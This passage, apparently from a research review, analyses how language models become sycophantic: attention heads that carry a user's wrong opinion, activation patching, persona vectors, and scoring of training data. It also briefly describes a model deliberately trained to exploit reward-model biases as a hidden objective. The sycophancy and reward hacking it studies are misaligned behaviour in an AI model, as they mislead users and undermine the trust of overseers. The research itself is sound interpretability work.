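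In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found more shared machinery by looking at attention heads. In twelve models, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between correct and incorrect user claims, then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user present. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Disabling the shared heads raised that model's sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed.

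The shared heads therefore seem to help a model resist a mistaken user rather than make it generally eager to please. The large overlap is also partly expected, because both rankings compare something false with something true, not replies that give in with replies that hold firm. When Pandey compared agreement and disagreement on questions of opinion, many of the same heads were involved, but the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

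### A shared factor or separate mechanisms

The best evidence for a shared factor is that Gemma 3's fact and opinion vectors can substitute for each other. The common shift across the three characters and the success of broad sycophancy vectors also support one. But *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* notes that a vector averaged over mixed examples will overlap with every feature those examples contain. Such a vector can reduce several forms of sycophancy at once even if they have nothing else in common.

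Llama's poor transfer between facts and opinions is evidence for separate mechanisms, and so is the way sycophancy changes during training. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues followed, supervised fine-tuning made models back down less on facts but become much more sycophantic in personal advice. A single internal feature could produce both changes only if training also changed how that feature affected each behavior.

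Both sides have to consider how researchers chose their examples, because a direction captures every difference between the two sets of examples. Baez and colleagues found that a probe could almost perfectly distinguish conversations about facts from conversations about opinions, whether or not the model had given in. Differences in topic and language may therefore explain some of the apparent separation between two kinds of sycophancy. Balancing praise across true and false replies removes one confound, but it also removes any natural tendency for praise and agreement to occur together.

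Different forms of sycophancy could share a factor earlier in the model's computation, even if the directions measured for them at the end of a finished reply are perpendicular. For example, a model might first estimate how much reassurance a user wants, then pass that estimate to separate mechanisms for praise, agreement and comfort. To test this, researchers would need replies that the model wrote itself, scored for every form of sycophancy. They could vary how much reassurance the user seems to want, look for an activation that tracks it, and check whether altering that activation changes all the forms together.

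The evidence so far favors several partly overlapping features, and how much they overlap depends on the model. These features could still all stem from one bias in human ratings. If raters choose a reply that both praises the user and endorses a mistake, the label applies to the whole reply, so preference training can strengthen whatever mechanisms produced the praise or the endorsement.

Different biases in human ratings could also strengthen the same sycophancy feature. Some raters may reward agreement because they share the user's misconception, and others because they want to spare the user's feelings. Researchers therefore cannot infer how many biases were in the training data from the number of sycophancy features in the model.

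## How a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer

A sycophancy direction marks a difference between activations but doesn't show the steps by which a user's words lead to a wrong answer. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces those steps in the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using factual questions on which the user states a mistaken opinion.

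### Three versions of one question

In one multiple-choice question, the correct answer is helium, labeled (D), and hydrogen is labeled (B). In the plain run, the prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model answers (D). In the deceptive run, the user adds, "I believe the answer is (B)," and the model answers (B). Both prompts end with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token should be a letter.

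Comparing these two runs would not isolate the effect of the opinion, because their outputs differ, and so will every component that helps produce the letter, including components that do the same job on any question. The researchers therefore added a label-swapped run, which contains no opinion and labels helium (B) and hydrogen (D) without moving the text of the options. The model answers (B) again, this time correctly. A component that matters in both the deceptive and the label-swapped run probably helps select an answer, while one that matters only in the deceptive run probably handles the opinion.

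The questions came from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU. The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still chose the correct answer after every swap of labels or option texts, and switched to a wrong answer when the user endorsed it. Llama switched on about a third of the questions it reliably answered. If several wrong opinions made the model switch, the researchers used the one with the strongest effect. Because of this selection, the results describe what happens when a model gives in and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

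### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find when the opinion starts to matter. One layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the plain run into the other two runs and checked how far the original answer returned. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. For the helium question, let Δ be the logit of D minus the logit of B. The normalized logit difference at layer l is

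(Δ_patched(l) − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

The target is the run that receives the copied activation. A normalized difference of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run. If patching raises Δ in the deceptive run to 1, the normalized difference is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5.

In Llama's label-swapped runs, this value stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, whereas in the deceptive runs it began to rise around layer 12. The last token therefore receives information about the opinion several layers before it receives a letter to output. Chen and colleagues call the first step "opinion registration" and the second "answer retrieval."

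They confirmed the timing of retrieval with the logit lens, a method nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer, by applying the model's final output step to that layer. Through layer 16, the four letters were about equally likely. From layer 17, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run, as did that of the user's letter in the deceptive run. The lens does not detect the opinion at layer 12 because it detects only information already in the form the output step uses.

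### The heads that carry the opinion

The researchers then patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onward, the heads with large effects in the deceptive runs also had large effects in the label-swapped runs (correlation 0.85). In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, because some heads mattered mainly when the user had stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues call the early group opinion heads and the late group answer retrieval heads.

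Linear probes led to the same conclusion. In deceptive runs, the user's wrong answer was easy to read from the output of the opinion heads, but the correct answer was not. The answer retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in plain runs and the user's answer in deceptive runs, so they seem to fetch whichever answer the model is about to give.

Because of the screening, Llama agreed with the user in 100% of the deceptive runs. Patching its four strongest opinion heads together reduced agreement to 13.5%. Patching needs a matching run without the opinion, which a developer would not have in ordinary use, so the researchers also tried ablation. The table compares the three models, and its last two columns give the largest effects, in percentage points, of ablating any single opinion head.

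| Model | Retrieval begins at layer | Heads patched | Agreement remaining | Accuracy gained in deceptive runs | Accuracy lost in plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 | 5.3 |

In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion is spread over more heads than in Llama. Patching 20 heads in Gemma reached 13.1%, about the level reached by patching four in Llama. Ablating a small group of heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy in plain runs. But the stated opinions were always wrong, so the test does not show whether a user's correct opinion would still influence the altered model's answers.

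### The same heads with different wording

An opinion head might only copy the letter B from the user's sentence. To test this, Chen and colleagues used TriviaQA questions, which have no lettered options. Eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as before. Eight of ten also recurred when the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed another, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The heads therefore respond to the answer the user means, however the user expresses it. Most of them also have this role in Llama's base model.

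The researchers next asked whether opinion heads carry the answer itself or only a reference to it, such as "the one the user named". They copied each head's output from one TriviaQA question into an unrelated one. If a head carried "hydrogen", hydrogen should have become a more likely answer to the second question. Answer retrieval heads had this effect, and opinion heads had it only about a fifth as strongly. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a reference that later heads resolve. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because retrieval heads write answers in a form ready for output, while anything an opinion head carries must still pass through later layers.

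### "Are you sure?" involves other heads

A user can also apply pressure without naming an answer. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the early heads' effects correlated at 0.27 with their effects when the user named an answer, and the two cases shared only four of their top ten heads. Some heads reduced agreement when the user named an answer but contributed to the change of answer when the user expressed only doubt.

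Several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer, leading the model to give a different one. The probes alone do not establish this, because the heads may encode the first answer only because it appears in the conversation. Mistral gave a similar result, but Gemma abandoned its answer in only 12 usable examples, too few to analyze.

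Many studies of sycophancy use this kind of pushback, including the one in which Genadi and colleagues steered attention heads. In an early example, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and the older Llama 2 chat models. Llama 2 13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9% of questions and changed 81% of its correct answers.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers compared how the model responds to a user who doubts its answer and to one who says, "I do think that is true, are you sure?" They replaced each head's output in the first case with its output in the second, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for starting its reply with "Apologies" instead of "Yes". Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. As the researchers disabled these heads one by one, the apology rate fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy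 after the challenge rose from 30% to 44%. The smaller change in accuracy is unsurprising, since they chose the heads for their effect on the apology.

Pinpoint tuning trains only the selected attention heads, teaching the model to keep correct answers and fix wrong ones. In Llama 2 13B, tuning 64 heads raised the share of correct answers the model kept when challenged from 19% to 87%. Tuning the whole model raised that share to 84% but lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 34% to 25%. After pinpoint tuning, math accuracy was 35%.

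Tuning 64 heads chosen at random still raised the share to 74%, about 13 points less than tuning the selected heads, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right heads. The experiment is good evidence that changing a few heads can change the behavior, but weaker evidence that the selected heads normally cause it. The improvement also hardly carried over to stated opinions, where agreement fell only from 83.5% to 81.3% on the questions from Perez and colleagues. One might expect this if bare doubt and stated opinions act through partly different heads.

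### Whose opinion it is

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a stated opinion has more effect when the user claims expertise. They placed a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions and tested seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The stated answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

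In other versions, the opinion came from a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject, such as a researcher. It was presented as either the user's ("I believe") or someone else's ("they believe"). The table shows the percentage of cases in which models chose the stated wrong answer. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Claimed expertise | Llama 3.1 8B, "I" | Llama 3.1 8B, "they" | Average of seven, "I" | Average of seven, "they" |
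|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 48.7 | 23.9 | 62.8 | 43.5 |
| Intermediate | 47.5 | 37.6 | 60.9 | 46.2 |
| Advanced | 45.8 | 35.3 | 62.3 | 48.1 |

When the user spoke in the first person, claimed expertise made almost no difference to agreement on average. Putting the opinion in the third person lowered agreement in every model. Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 13.6 points, but their detailed results imply a drop of 14 to 19 points, depending on the level of expertise.

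They conclude that models ignore expertise because they do not represent it internally. Near the end of the network, the average activations for the three levels of expertise were very similar, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.997, while the average for prompts with a bare opinion pointed almost exactly the other way. But when three of the averages nearly coincide, the method forces the fourth to point in the opposite direction, because principal component analysis subtracts the overall mean and the averages of four equally large groups must then sum to zero. The three expertise prompts also share an extra introductory sentence, which may be enough to group them together.

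The third-person results suggest that expertise does affect the model's answer. Llama followed a beginner's opinion 24% of the time and more experienced people's opinions 35% to 38% of the time. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a much stronger pattern on medical licensing questions. Each question ended with a hint that a certain person thinks the answer is, say, B. The same wrong hint changed 68 answers when it came from a first-year medical student, 117 from a third-year student and 291 from a chief resident. When the source was a board-certified physician, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions it had originally answered correctly fell to 15%.

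The two studies differ in subject, grammatical person and whether the opinion comes before or after the question, so it is unclear which difference matters most. It is also partly reasonable for a model to follow a physician more often than a student on medical questions.

### Does the right answer form first?

Researchers disagree about what happens to the correct answer when a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Some think the model first computes the correct answer, or at least represents that the user is wrong, and later layers override it. Others think the opinion influences the computation from the start, so the model never selects the correct answer. If the model does represent the user's error, a monitor might detect that signal while the model is agreeing.

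Wang and colleagues describe their results as an override of learned knowledge in the late layers. Using the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the model began to clearly favor the user's answer around layer 19. But they report that when the user had stated an opinion, the model didn't develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer, which fits biased retrieval better than override.

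Their patching experiment does not distinguish between the two accounts. Copying activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced sycophancy, and copying in the other direction induced it. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer. The answer is nearly finished by then, so swapping activations would change the output under either account.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives further support for biased retrieval. The paper studied the effect of passages arguing for a wrong answer, and in Llama 3 it traced most of that effect to a few middle-layer attention heads. The strongest of them are in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. These heads copy whichever option they attend to. When persuasion succeeds, they attend to the promoted answer instead of the correct one, and their output changes abruptly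 rather than gradually.

Chen and colleagues found the influence of the user's opinion at the last token, while Sun and colleagues found that persuasive text changes the representations of the options. This difference may depend on the order of the prompt, because a token in these models can draw only on earlier text, and the persuasive passages came before the options.

Joswin and colleagues take a third position, that a hint from an authority erases the correct answer. They trained probes to identify the correct letter from activations in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where Gemma 2 9B followed the physician's hint, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. Random guessing would give 25%, so the probes were consistently predicting the hinted letter.

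Such a result shows that the model now represents the hinted letter where it would normally represent the correct one. The correct answer may still be represented elsewhere, because the probes were trained to find it only at the last token of runs without a hint. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma reasons correctly that a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis will have low urinary bicarbonate, then picks the physician's option, which lists it as high. In that case, at least, Gemma retained the medical knowledge and only its choice of option changed.

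Joswin and colleagues also computed how the hint changed the activations for each question. Adding that change to a run without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the switched answers, but adding the average change over all questions did no better than adding a random vector. They conclude that the signal is tied to each question's content. A simpler explanation is that the change mainly specifies which letter to choose, and averaging over hints for A, B, C and D cancels it out. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would test this. The same problem could affect any search of the last token's activations for one general direction for giving in, such as Aamir and Bin Adil's.

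### Heads that track truth

Pandey makes the most explicit case for override, arguing that models register the user's error and agree anyway. The main evidence is the overlap, described in the previous section, between the attention heads that respond to mistaken opinions and those that respond to false statements. Pandey also traced the connections between heads in Gemma 2 2B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In both models, the connections' effects on sycophancy correlated with their effects on factual falsehoods at above 0.97.

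Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's shared heads probably track truth, not the user's opinion. The user states an opinion in both versions of Pandey's prompts, so comparing them isolates only the effect of the opinion being false. The ablation results also suggest that the shared heads and the opinion heads have different functions. Removing opinion heads makes a model agree less, while removing the shared heads made Gemma 2 2B agree much more.

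This objection weakens the claim that Pandey found the mechanism of sycophancy, but not the claim that models register errors, which requires heads that track truth. It is harder to tell whether those heads signal an error when the model agrees with a wrong opinion. Gemma 2 2B resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, so its average signal may come mostly from cases where it did not give in.

Qwen3-8B provides a better test because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. A probe trained to separate right from wrong opinions in this model also separated true from false statements, with an AUC of 0.85. Qwen therefore seems to represent something about the error even when it agrees. But disabling the shared heads reduced Qwen's agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma, so the heads do not have the same function in every model. When Pandey ranked the heads in Llama 3.1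 8B by patching, the overlap was much smaller, with only 3 of the top 15 in common.

Pandey's logit-lens results, which compare trials in which the model resisted the user with trials in which it agreed, are less persuasive. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the two groups differed most before the final layer and less at the end. Llama 3.1 70B had no such peak before its final layer. Pandey interprets the peak in the two smaller models as detection of the error followed by override. But if a model detected the error in both groups and overrode that detection in only one, the groups should look similar in the middle layers and separate later. An early gap suggests that the model was already processing the two groups differently.

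The two accounts are compatible if they describe different parts of the network. Chen and colleagues show when a letter reaches the last token, but the model may already have identified helium as the answer by then. The plain and label-swapped runs share that information, so copying it from one to the other would change nothing. Disabling a few opinion heads also restores the correct answer, so the model must still have access to the knowledge it needs.

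When the user's opinion names an answer, biased retrieval is the better-supported explanation of how the model chooses the wrong option. Pandey also found that a signal of the error can exist elsewhere in the model at the same time. Suppression is more plausible when the user only expresses doubt, because the model has already given the correct answer and the user offers no alternative.

### Short answers and models of modest size

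The detailed account of opinion heads comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may have more components that can compensate when some are disabled. When Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama 3.1 70B with their averages, agreement changed no more than when random heads were replaced, although removing a direction from the residual stream still had an effect. Disabling a few opinion heads might likewise do little in a model of that size.

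The method also depends on short factual questions, because their wrong answers begin with a known token and researchers can measure at each layer how strongly the model prefers the wrong answer to the correct one. Flattery and long personal advice have no such token. A reply may excuse a user's conduct through framing, emphasis and omissions over several paragraphs. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same heads carry a user's preferences in long dialogues, and none of these experiments tests whether those heads contribute to unearned praise.

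## What post-training changes inside the model, and how far it can be traced to the reward

Most of the attention heads that carry a user's opinion in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B already do so in its base model. A component that makes a tuned model sycophantic may therefore have formed before post-training, and researchers who examine only the tuned model cannot tell whether it did. A few studies compare a model's internals at different stages of training, or measure how strongly the training data activate a sycophancy direction.

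### Sycophancy vectors early in pretraining

A *persona vector* is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, humor or sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025. It needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses. They use the resulting vectors to steer the model, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data.

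*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and asked what Alex would do in some situation. They used a judge model to discard responses that were incoherent or did not show the trait. They then steered with each vector and measured how much the trait increased in responses to 20 neutral prompts.

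Usable vectors began to appear within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Text from earlier checkpoints was too incoherent for the method to work, so the model may have represented some traits even sooner. The traits emerged at different points, and humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, only the sycophancy vector stayed close to its initial position.

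Vectors from pretraining checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained model. Even vectors from very early checkpoints worked, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Results were qualitatively similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

OLMo 3 therefore had a direction that could produce sycophancy long before its developers trained it on any preference data. Finding such a direction in a finished assistant is not evidence that human ratings created it. But the vectors come from text about a sycophantic character, and any model that can write dialogue for a flatterer needs some representation of flattery. The steering results show that this representation can make the assistant sycophantic, but not that the assistant uses it when it is sycophantic without steering.

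Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it, mostly by suppressing it during DPO. Steering toward sycophancy became more effective after SFT and less effective after DPO. This seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' finding that DPO nearly tripled how often the same model abandoned correct answers.

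The two results measure different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the steered score minus the unsteered score. This difference can shrink because the unsteered score has risen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises sycophancy from 20 to 70 before DPO and from 40 to 75 after it. The steering effect drops from 50 points to 35, even though the model has become more sycophantic both with and without steering. A weaker steering effect therefore does not show that DPO suppressed sycophancy.

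### Recognizing that someone is there

If the direction already existed, post-training may have changed what activates it. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues propose one such change. A base model continues text that need not be directed at anyone, while a tuned model replies to someone. They call this orientation toward a listener *addressivity*, following the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. They hypothesize that post-training rewards a model for satisfying the person it addresses, so the model becomes more inclined to agree when it recognizes that it is addressing someone.

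To find features for addressivity, they ran sparse autoencoders on texts that differed in only one cue. The cue was the chat template (the model's own or one it had not seen in training), the instruction (to respond to a user or to continue a text), or the person holding an opinion ("I" or someone such as "my friend"). For each cue, they kept the feature whose average activation rose most when there was an addressee and the one whose average activation fell most.

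To check that the features were related to addressees, they then altered the model's weights so that no component could write along a feature's direction, and asked the model whom the next speaker in a four-person chat was addressing. Accuracy fell in most cases, in both base and tuned models. Without the change, both kinds of model did about equally well, so they had apparently learned to recognize addressees in pretraining.

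Steering with these features changed sycophancy much more consistently in the tuned models than in the base models. The change was statistically significant and in the intended direction in 58 of 60 tests on the tuned Gemma 2 9B and 54 of 60 on the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In the base versions, the counts were 0 and 4 out of 32. The table covers the features from the second comparison, which had the strongest effects. Validation is the rate at which the model validated Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be at fault, minus the human rate, in percentage points.

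| Model | Measure | Text-continuation feature added | No steering | Conversation feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | Abandons correct answer | 61.4% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| | Validation | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | Abandons correct answer | 73.5% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| | Validation | 41.2 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Abandons correct answer | 29.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
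| | Validation | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Abandons correct answer | 67.0% | 72.1% | 75.4% |
| | Validation | 25.4 | 50.0 | 62.3 |

The difference between base and tuned models is clearest for validation. On pushback, the text-continuation feature reduced the base Llama's retreats by 18 points and the tuned Llama's by only 5. The counts also slightly overstate the evidence, because one SAE feature in the tuned Llama ranked first for both the chat template and the pronouns, so ten of that model's 60 results appear twice.

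Some of the contrast may come from differences in steering strength. For each feature, the researchers chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test, within 5% of normal. For the conversation feature, that strength was 70 in the tuned Gemma but only 7 in the base version. The pronoun features allow a fairer comparison. The one for first-person opinions raised validation in the tuned Gemma from 50.2 to 61.5 points at a strength of 5, and had almost no effect in the base model at a strength of 7.

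The researchers also steered the tuned models with random features, which did not raise validation comparably but, in Llama, lowered it from 50.0 points to between 38 and 46. The researchers ran this control on only 100 examples per benchmark and compared most results with the score for the full set, so the choice of examples may explain the drop. If it does not, disturbing the model in any direction could account for part of the reduction from Llama's text-continuation feature.

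### The same feature before and after post-training

Because the base and tuned models had different features, Sun and colleagues steered both versions of each model with the conversation feature from the base version. They reduced the tests to questions with one-word answers. In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was right. In the other, the model had to say whether a Reddit poster was at fault when the community had said yes.

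They also extracted a sycophancy feature, which was more active when the model gave the sycophantic answer, and measured how much its activation fell when they ablated the conversation feature:

suppression = (A − A′) / A

A is the sycophancy feature's average activation before the ablation, and A′ is its average activation afterward. A suppression of 100% means that the feature's activation fell to zero, and a negative value means that the feature became more active.

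| Test | Model | Rise in sycophantic answers when steered, points | Suppression after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit verdicts | Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.5 | 9% |
| | Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 7.8 | 74% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, base | 19.8 | 64% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 36.8 | 100% |
| MMLU | Gemma 2 9B, base | 2.5 | −197% |
| | Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 36.4 | −11% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0 | −6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.4 | 98% |

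Steering had a larger effect in the tuned model than in the base model in all four comparisons, although for Llama on MMLU it mostly shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" without changing the answer. Ablation also had a larger effect in the tuned model, except for Gemma on MMLU, where removing the conversation feature nearly tripled the sycophancy feature's activation in the base model and raised it by 11% in the tuned one.

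Sun and colleagues point out that the increase was smaller in the tuned model. But under the hypothesis, removing the conversation feature should reduce the activation, and it did not do so in either version. Steering the tuned Gemma with the same feature still made it endorse wrong answers far more often, so the conversation feature may affect this model's answers without acting through the sycophancy feature.

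The sycophancy feature may also be too broad. On MMLU, the researchers found it by comparing "Yes" with "No" answers when the user was always wrong. This comparison would also pick out a feature that is active whenever the model says yes, even to a user who is right. Adding questions on which the user is right would distinguish such a feature from one specific to sycophancy.

In the later layers of the 2B model that Sun and colleagues trained to talk to "John", attention to the user's name was lower for John than for names that had not appeared in training. The last layer's activations separated sycophantic answers from other answers, but did not separate answers by the person addressed. The model processed the familiar name differently, but this difference did not show up in its sycophancy.

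These experiments make it likely that post-training strengthens the connection between recognizing an addressee and pleasing them, at least for social sycophancy. But they don't show which stage is responsible, because Google's and Meta's tuned models had gone through both SFT and preference training, and the steering experiments did not test the checkpoints in between.

### Scoring the training data

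Yang and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction from the final versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, then measured how strongly the data from each training stage activated it.

Contrastive activation addition on 450 of the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues produced a direction in the model's activations. A second direction, from a separate set of questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first, so the result did not depend on the particular questions.

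To test the direction on open-ended text, they steered the models on 20 prompts in which a user seeks approval for a dubious opinion, a false belief, weak work or a bad plan. In one, a teacher has told a class that blood is blue until it is exposed to air. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
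| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

Adding the direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic. The researchers also tested three random directions of the same size at layer 15. Each changed a model's score by at most 7 points, and the average change across the three was at most 4 points in each model. Adding the direction to OLMo 3 had almost no effect, though subtracting it lowered the score on 12 of the 20 prompts and raised it on none. Steering OLMo 3 at layer 15 instead of layer 13 worked somewhat better, raising the score by 7.2 points, but the researchers used the layer 13 direction to score the data.

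The score of a training example x is

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

Here ā(x) is the model's average activation over the tokens of the response, or over the whole text for pretraining documents. μ is the average over a sample of all the training data, and v̂ is the sycophancy direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example lies further along the direction than the average example.

| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
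|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| SFT responses | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preferred responses in preference data | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Preferred minus rejected response | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |

The pretraining scores for Tülu 3 come from public web and math text because Meta has not released the data behind its base model. SFT and preference data score about the same on average in SmolLM3, while preference data score higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. The models were trained on far more SFT examples than preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family are all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models are probably exposed to the most sycophancy during SFT, though they call the scores suggestive, not proof of cause.

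### What the scores pick up

The highest-ranked datasets do not look sycophantic. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring data are math word problems about invented people. In a typical example, the response calculates what a Mr. Johnson will spend on entry fees and snacks when he takes his three children to the pool. For SmolLM3, the top dataset contains summaries, including one in which Michael is pleased with a project's progress.

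Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tend to describe named individuals and to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring data are drier and more factual. The direction may therefore respond to a cheerful or personal style. Training on such data could still make a model warmer, but a correct solution to Mr. Johnson's problem does not teach it to defer to a mistaken user.

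The method makes this kind of confusion likely because it extracts the direction at a single answer letter and then applies it to whole responses. As an invented example, suppose a 200-token reply agrees with a false claim at one decisive token, which scores 5, and every other token scores 0. The reply's average score is 0.025. A harmless reply whose cheerful wording adds 0.1 at every token would score four times as high. Very short answers have the opposite problem because one or two tokens determine the average. Yang and colleagues report that these answers receive extreme scores and account for some of the highest-scoring examples.

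The researchers' own multiple-choice check raises another doubt. At full strength, adding the direction to SmolLM3 lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.83 to 0.65, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.57. Adding the direction pushed the model toward the option "Agree" even when the user's stated view called for "Disagree". It still did so when the researchers swapped the order of the options, which gave "Agree" a different letter.

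The direction therefore represents, at least in part, a tendency to say yes. The 20 open-ended prompts could not reveal this because each ends with a request for agreement, such as "Reliable, isn't it?", so a model that simply says yes more often will look sycophantic on all of them.

For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also depends on which version of the model is used to score them. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction and activations from each base model. The new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.91 for OLMo 3 and 0.66 for SmolLM3, but at 0.18 for Tülu 3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These scores therefore give little support to claims about which datasets taught Tülu 3 to be sycophantic.

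These problems affect two findings less. Subtracting the direction lowered average sycophancy in all three models' open-ended replies, so the direction has some connection to the behavior. Comparing the preferred and rejected responses in a pair also removes many differences in topic and format, because both answer the same prompt.

### Exposure and contrast

Comparing scores within pairs is also closer to what preference training uses. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so it is reasonable to measure their average score. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If both responses score 0.066, the pair does not push the model along the direction, however high that score is.

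Blank and colleagues' label swap illustrates the difference. It nearly stopped OLMo 3 from backing down under pushback, even though the model saw the same texts. Multiplying the average score by the amount of data therefore cannot show that SFT contributes more than preference training.

In all three families, the preferred response scored higher on average than the rejected one. The same was true when Yang and colleagues scored the pairs with the base models, which had not yet been trained on these data. The preference data therefore favored the direction even before the models were trained on them.

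The differences are small, however. In OLMo 3, the gap of 0.020 within pairs is about a sixth of the gap between pretraining text and SFT responses. The median gap within pairs is zero, so a minority of pairs produces most of the effect. A slight bias could still add up over OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, but the scores do not measure how much it changes the model.

AI models or rules about model size supplied many of the labels in these recipes, so the comparison provides little evidence about human raters. Yang and colleagues therefore also scored about 1,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which Reddit users voted on replies that other people had written. The more popular reply scored higher by 0.006 to 0.010 on average. This gap was a third to a half of the gap in the models' own preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and about a quarter for SmolLM3.

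The reply that voters preferred scored higher along the direction in only 52% to 53% of pairs. With a sample of this size, chance alone would often produce a share 1.6 points away from 50%, and the three models scored largely the same pairs, so their results are not independent. The result fits a slight human preference for whatever the direction measures, which may again be warmth or a positive tone. Most voters were also judging replies to someone else's question, so the data do not show what people prefer when a reply concerns them.

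Retraining would test the scores directly. Researchers could remove the highest-scoring examples from the SFT data, remove the same number at random in a second run, and compare how sycophantic the two models become. To separate sycophancy from style, a third run could keep the high-scoring examples but rewrite them in a drier tone. This method would not work for OLMo 3's final stage, where the model's agreement with users' opinions rose most, because the developers released the prompts and rewards for that stage but not the responses.

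### The measurements missing from a full trace

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models. Because the source of the flaw is known, researchers can use such a model to test whether sparse autoencoders and other tools can recover a trained objective. But the experimenters made this objective much more explicit than any set of ratings would, so the model cannot show how a slight preference among ordinary raters would appear inside a model.

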